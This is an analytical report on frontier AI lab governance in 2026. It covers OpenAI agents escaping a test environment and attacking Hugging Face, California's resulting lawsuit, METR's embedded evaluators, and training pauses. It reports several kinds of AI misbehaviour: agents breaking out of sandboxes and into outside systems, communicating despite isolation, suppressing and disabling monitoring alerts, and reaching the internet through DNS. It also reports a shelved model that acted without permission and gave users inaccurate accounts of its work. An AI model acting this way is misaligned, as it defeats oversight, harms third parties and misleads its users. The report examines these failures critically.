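Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier that year, at Anthropic. In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he wrote that both companies were acting irresponsibly and gambling with people's lives. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

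That belief is close to the reasoning behind the February rewrite. Coxon called it an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was more hopeful about cooperation, and thought that warning shots such as the break-in at Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on the pace of progress.

He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The same report mentions a safety researcher who had left Anthropic earlier in the year to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger.

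Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and his published statements do not describe managers overruling him on a particular model or test. He is a useful witness to what his colleagues say in private, but he had been at Anthropic for less than a year. The channel for reporting breaches would not have helped him, because the policy does not forbid taking part in a race.

Anthropic made no immediate comment. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reported that he thought Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to solve superintelligence alignment.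 He wrote this publicly while still a manager at Anthropic, which is some evidence that the company keeps its promise about non-disparagement.

Executives had already joined a broader call for a way to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that industry, governments and society might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that competition put companies under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

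So many executives signed the letter that it was hardly a revolt. It called for the option of slowing down, so a chief executive could sign it without changing any training runs. But the letter made it harder for any of these companies to dismiss the concern as the view of a few unhappy researchers.

### Anthropic's training pause and Amodei's essay

Anthropic had by then slowed some of its own work. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described a several-week pause in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains. It had also halted external cyber evaluations. Its models, like OpenAI's, had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

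Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the RSP did not require it. The August pause shows that this freedom was real, and that pausing without other companies can be worthwhile when the problem is in a company's own training. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop developing a frontier model, because the pause covered only some environments and the leadership could end it when it chose.

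Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. There is no direct evidence that Coxon prompted the essay, despite the timing, and Amodei had already signed the July letter.

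The essay answered part of Coxon's complaint, since both men wanted a coordinated slowdown. They disagreed about what a company should do until there is one. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. He also found that the company presented self-improving AI systems as central to its business plan and claimed it would lose to competitors without them. Coxon had resigned over work on such systems.

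### What METR can see and do at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

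Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' internal design) are off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people cannot read, for example, the model would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator might need to know about the design to see why.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may then describe the kind of material removed and challenge the decision in public, without revealing the material itself.

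These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing for their trade secrets, wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately and publish promptly, and disclose any limits on access.

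METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

METR can report, but the published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But bank regulators can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank does not choose its examiner. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," while John Strand of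 Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

METR's reports could still affect a decision through the trustees and directors, who otherwise get their information largely from the chief executive and his officer. A critical report would give them an independent reason to ask for a further review or, where the policy requires their approval of a Risk Report, to withhold it.

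### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI also promised to embed evaluators, and it ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. METR said the findings were redacted in places. The redactions alone do not show that OpenAI hid anything embarrassing, since a report on a company's security could help an attacker. But readers cannot check whether the missing passages would have changed their view of the findings.

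Anthropic's terms address this problem more directly, because METR can say publicly when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. OpenAI's first full phase, announced in November, has more evaluators than the pilot, but there is no sign that they can halt a release either. The evaluators could still give the board's Safety and Security Committee information that doesn't come from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

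## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California's lawsuit

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

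The account of the emails comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in late September. Its reporters saw the messages, but the article names neither the senders nor the executives who answered. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, and that staff had been raising concerns about the tests for months. The headline is slightly unfair, since the executives did reply, although they prioritized the release date. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

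OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He conceded "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the emails in his published reply.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats raised the warnings in a letter to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings on 31 August, when it replied to an earlier letter about the attack. How bad that omission was depends on what the first letter had asked. The Democrats' source for the warnings was the newspaper, so their letter is not independent evidence that the warnings were made.

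### Who could have ordered better monitoring

Employees told The New York Times that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Altman was not closely involved. It isn't known whether Brockman or Stuckey wrote the replies to the two employees.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have helped the employees much, because it requires safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not announce such a model until September. The two employees were worried about the period when a powerful model is running inside the company before anyone has decided whether to release it. No public evidence shows that their dispute reached the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

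The executives had a reasonable argument for speed, because tests show whether a model is dangerous, and a slow test delays that knowledge along with the product. But the employees wanted OpenAI to watch the models more closely during tests, and were not reported to be asking for fewer of them. Closer monitoring takes computing power and staff time and may slow a test down, which is presumably why the schedule became an issue.

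Outside researchers also found OpenAI hard to warn. In July the security firm Hacktron told the company that it had found a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group's report of a flaw that exposed users' chat logs made no progress until one of its researchers contacted friends at the company. Both cases involve intruders getting in rather than agents getting out, so they are only indirect evidence about how OpenAI monitored its tests. But they make it easier to believe the employees' claim that the company was slow to act on warnings.

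### The breach and the missed signs

Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that OpenAI was evaluating internal research models when the agents escaped. OpenAI has said that the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased one. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

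In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody had told the attacking agents to attack anyone, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to its August report, OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. California alleges that there had been signs for weeks that agents were escaping and misusing other organisations' resources, and that OpenAI ignored or missed them.

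After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This is the best support for the two employees because it comes from the company that had turned them down, but it doesn't prove that they had this particular test in mind.

On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident, Constantin reported. If that is right, the better monitoring that employees had asked for could have stopped the attack. But OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what had happened, so the replay was an easy test, and somebody would still have had to read the alert and stop the agents. In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress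 monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which makes monitoring a weaker safeguard.

### California's two claims

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Other states had already demanded more openness from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition that did so, and fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

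The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company and the nonprofit that controls it as defendants. Its first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. California's SB 53 was written for AI, but it mostly covers catastrophic risks, and its definition of a reportable incident largely depends on death or injury, so it is a poor fit for a break-in that hurt nobody.

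The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three.

| Claim | What the state must prove | Where OpenAI can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive the public; the state need not prove intent or find a customer who relied on them | The statements were true, or too vague to mislead anyone |
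| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke some other law in the course of business | Laws against hacking usually require a person who acted knowingly |
| Unfair practice | Under one common test, the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct | Testing dangerous models is itself useful for safety |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, affecting a considerable number of people | The July attack had one main victim, and most of the wider harm is still a risk |

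The fraud charge looks the easiest to prove. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If it did, its own admission about monitoring is a serious problem. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone did. OpenAI could argue that people who pay for ChatGPT don't choose it based on how the company runs its laboratory, but business customers, at least, probably do care whether their supplier's agents might attack them.

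The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite having evidence that its defences were too weak. Breaking an internal policy is not normally illegal, but a company that tells the public about its safeguards and then skips them may have misled people. The policies also show what OpenAI thought a careful developer should do.

Bonta objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections in its public models when it experiments with new ones. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI has a good reason to do this in some tests, where refusals would hide what a model can do. But the test environment and the people watching it then become the main protection for everyone else, and the state's case is much stronger on both.

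The public nuisance claim is harder to prove. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anything connected to the internet, and that this harm outweighs the social value of such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The New Mexico judge who found that Meta had created a public nuisance had years of evidence about harm to teenagers, while Bonta can point to one large attack, some smaller ones and a danger that may grow. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they usually want good evidence that the harm is coming.

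Whether OpenAI knew of the danger could decide this claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise says that OpenAI "knowingly" tested dangerous models without adequate protection. He points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The two employees' emails would be better evidence than those general warnings, because in them the employees reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its own tests.

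No court has ruled on either claim. Six days after the filing, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

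Bonta's press statement calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which is easy to misread as a count of 80 cyberattacks. An agent that visits a website it was not supposed to visit might count as a loss of control, and so might one that steals data. Pusateri said OpenAI had not found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the state counters with a case from June, when an agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

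That incident also matters because it happened in June, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. It would help the state whether or not OpenAI knew about it at the time. If OpenAI knew, it had a clear warning that its agents could get out and break into somebody else's computers. If OpenAI learned of it only later, the incident is further evidence of poor monitoring.

A developer that reviews its logs thoroughly and reports every doubtful case will also have a higher total than one that does neither. Without comparable figures from Anthropic, Google or Meta, nobody can tell whether 80 is a lot.

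### The subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the end of the month. He also asked anyone with information about such incidents to contact his office, an invitation open to OpenAI's staff (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit followed about six weeks later.

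According to the complaint, OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hold many meetings and still hand over few documents. Six weeks is also a short time to produce records of more than 80 incidents, and some of those records might help an attacker if they leaked. But OpenAI had evidently counted the incidents, so it could presumably have given the state at least a list.

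Discovery in the lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the papers. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might achieve two things, a fuller account of what happened and a court order to improve monitoring and safeguards.

### Orders and penalties

California wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The two employees reportedly asked for the same measures. If the judge grants the injunction, a court will have decided an internal safety dispute, months after the July test but in time for later ones. Under the 2025 memorandum, by contrast, Bonta can defend the powers of OpenAI's safety committee but can't set testing rules himself.

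A judge could handle an order like this more easily than the halt to unsafe development that some other states demand. An inspector can check whether a company records what its agents do and whether someone reviews the alerts. It is harder to tell whether the monitoring is good enough, and the judge would probably need outside experts for that. The standard would also keep changing, since OpenAI reported in November that more capable models are harder to supervise.

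The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000, which is very little for a company of this size. But a court can also count misleading statements, or the people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations. If the court counted this way, OpenAI could owe far more for its assurances to customers than for its agents' break-ins.

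Bonta has also asked for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be difficult to calculate because the tests themselves earned nothing. The state would have to show that OpenAI made more money by cutting corners and releasing models sooner. The executives' reported reply to the two employees would help, since it gave the release schedule as the reason for going ahead.

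Any penalty against the nonprofit would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is also responsible for protecting. He may still have good reason to sue the nonprofit, because only its directors can overrule the company's leadership.

### Whether OpenAI is being singled out

Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI has also paused some of its training.

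He is right that OpenAI is not alone, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so a second suit is possible.

However, the argument is awkward for OpenAI in court. If every major developer had met this problem, the July attack was easier to foresee, and foreseeability is central to California's case. It also isn't usually a defence that the state could have sued other developers. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and has since criticised it, told The New York Times that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI. He said the company had very bad security and sloppy training, though he thought the others were not much better.

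Suing over "rogue" AI was likely to make headlines, but California had a lot to lose by driving the industry away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* reports that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in AI-related companies in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

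### How a safety promise becomes evidence

Like the states suing over ChatGPT, California doesn't need a contract with OpenAI to sue, because it treats the company's safety claims as statements to customers. If a company falsely says it monitors its tests, the state can sue over that statement without showing that a law required the monitoring.

A company's precise statement about its current practice, such as a claim of constant oversight, is the most useful kind to both prosecutors and the public. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for anyone to prove false, and a plan for the future is misleading mainly if the company never meant to carry it out or knew that it couldn't.

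In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over its public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated Nike's statements as commercial speech, which has less protection under the First Amendment, because the company was talking to potential buyers about its own business. OpenAI may argue that its essays on AI risk contribute to a public debate. That argument is plausible for an essay about the future, but much less so for a description of its own safeguards.

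Nike then stopped publishing its corporate responsibility reports and did not resume until 2005, after it had settled the case. AI companies could easily respond in a similar way, by promising less or by writing "may" where they used to write "will". OpenAI could model such changes on the separate framework it wrote for regulators, which critics found weaker on several points than its voluntary one.

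The lawsuit also risks discouraging disclosure, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports against it, including the October report on agents that disabled their monitoring. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and its lawyers may now regret that promise. The two employees' emails raise a similar problem inside the company, since an executive who fears legal discovery might tell staff to raise concerns by phone rather than in writing.

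I think the danger is greater for voluntary disclosures than for safety frameworks, because SB 53 makes the frameworks compulsory and forbids large developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Customers also want assurances before they give an agent access to their systems. A court could reduce the damage by imposing lower penalties for incidents that a company reported promptly. A law that required monitoring regardless of what the company had promised would be better still, since a developer could not avoid it by saying less.

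### The federal response

Congress has not passed such a law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry. Myrow describes it as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, though Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, and the agency had not announced any finding when California sued.

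The FTC enforces a nationwide ban on unfair or deceptive practices that resembles California's law. The agency would therefore not have to single out one company, which answers OpenAI's main complaint. But such investigations can take years, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this ban. Instead, it obtains an order or a settlement, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

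The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which Brockman and executives from five other technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that describes the July attack almost exactly.

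Nobody can sue to enforce the accord, but it may still have some legal effect because it is a public statement by each company about what its products will do. If a company repeated it to customers while knowing that its agents kept breaking into other people's systems, a state attorney general could try to use it against the company, as Bonta uses OpenAI's earlier promises. This would depend on state law surviving the federal government's attempts to limit it.

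Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, could take two forms. Congress could block state rules altogether, or it could set a minimum and let states go further. Representative Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act takes roughly the second approach, since Lau and colleagues report that it would override only state laws that are less strict.

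Even the second kind might not end California's case, because the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every business. A federal law that overrode only state rules about AI could leave both in place, but a more broadly written one might override them too. OpenAI and the other developers have good reason to care about how the federal law is worded, perhaps more than about the rules that would replace the states' own.

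### Brockman's donation

Brockman and his wife, Anna, have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group a combined $50 million. The group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress in the November 2026 elections. An affiliated nonprofit ran advertisements in favour of a single national standard instead of separate state rules.

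OpenAI said the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". The New York Times reported that the couple had pledged another $25 million but backed out, and Leading the Future would not discuss the report. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation because they could see where public opinion was going.

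Someone can consistently want strict national rules and oppose fifty different sets of state rules. But Leading the Future also supported candidates who campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation of any kind, and a Congress full of such members would be unlikely to pass strict rules. Brockman reportedly helped run security at OpenAI in the months before the attack, and then signed the White House accord for the company. His money supported candidates who would leave decisions like the one about monitoring largely to the companies.

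On the other side, Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal pre-emption, and Amodei has called overriding state rules "too blunt". Anthropic has commercial interests too, and strict rules may hurt a company with a reputation for caution less than its competitors.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. The result doesn't show how much either group's money achieved. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among other subjects. Committees of the new Congress will be able to subpoena OpenAI's emails without waiting for a trial in San Francisco.

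## How OpenAI came to pause training and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models and then cancelled the October release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. No court or regulator had ordered it to. These decisions are the best evidence that safety findings can prevail inside OpenAI even when acting on them causes delays and costs the company money. It is much less clear who argued for or against them, because OpenAI presented each decision as the company's own.

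### The summer pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The post doesn't give dates for the pause, but the pause had probably begun by 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

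OpenAI's second reason to slow down was GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the breach. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

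The Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of Critical models required some of what OpenAI did. Some Astra training continued in environments that met the new standard, which the rule arguably allows because it requires the company to specify safeguards, not to finish installing them. But OpenAI applied its strictest controls when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

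Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but its training data might have included those flaws. So OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

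The release began two days later. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. It argued that the safeguards were now strong enough. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

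OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". But in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the supply chain (software that other programs depend on), according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the tests were different, but OpenAI had relied largely on its own tests to conclude that Astra was ready.

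OpenAI had not announced a release date before it slowed down, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to The Deep View, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring. Two years earlier, the Superalignment team had struggled to get compute for similar research.

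### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. It had no permission to use the internet, but it reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

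That was a poor result for a procedure OpenAI had described a month earlier. Under the August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. It isn't clear that this alert had top priority. OpenAI found that its monitors had underrated some similar cases, and that when an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, reviewers had sometimes assumed its escape attempt had failed.

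OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. The summer pause was much narrower and had mainly covered reinforcement learning for models close to release. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

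The pause ended on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. By the company's count the pause had lasted 11 days, which means it began on the day of the incident (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training and abandoned the model involved in the incident. It had also used teams of its own agents to attack the new defences. These agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that none had given agents an easy route to the internet that they could also hide from its monitors.

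OpenAI set the condition for resuming training and decided for itself when it had met it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

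The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October also asked OpenAI to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). OpenAI had resumed training four weeks earlier. It did not announce this for three weeks, and the lawmakers had evidently missed the announcement when it came. Outsiders can't easily rely on a voluntary pause if the company can end it without telling them.

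### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its developer conference. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, it was better than earlier models at writing and at complex tasks without human help, and less likely to give up when a task became hard.

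GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These faults come partly from the model's persistence, since an agent that keeps going when a task is difficult may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

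None of this fits neatly into the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks. But after the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. That promise required the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, whether or not anyone at OpenAI cited it.

The cancellation was a setback for OpenAI, but a limited one, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. OpenAI said that the September training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra and that the DNS incident involved a different model. The test results therefore seem to have been a separate reason for holding GPT-6.1 Astra back.

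### Who made these decisions

Formally, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, Altman or someone he designates decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September mention neither body. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the company had not said who made the August decision.

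Several leaders publicly supported the summer pause. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Pachocki, who had returned to OpenAI after the 2023 crisis and was now its chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters before the announcement, and Brockman posted about it too. Their statements don't establish which of them proposed the pause or whether any of them had resisted it. Under the framework, Altman or his designate presumably approved it.

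The record for September is no better, since news reports attribute the wider pause to the company rather than to a person. They are slightly more specific about GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, and Jain publicly gave the reasons for shelving the model. Her teams probably recommended against the release, but the reports do not say who accepted that advice or whether the SAG reviewed it.

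The SSC's role is also unknown. Kolter had already described his committee's two formal requests for a delay when he testified that spring, so neither request can have been about these decisions.

The clearest change in who can decide is the 30-minute rule, which lets staff stop a training run without first persuading an executive. The two employees who complained about monitoring before July apparently lacked that power. The rule covers only emergencies during training, and leadership still decides on releases.

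### Safety teams move under research

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff in the same months. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left in July. Chen, the research chief, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

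The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper had described a similar arrangement, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether these people still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months after joining from Anthropic, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The change may also have been more gradual than the headline suggests, since OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams were already sharing the work.

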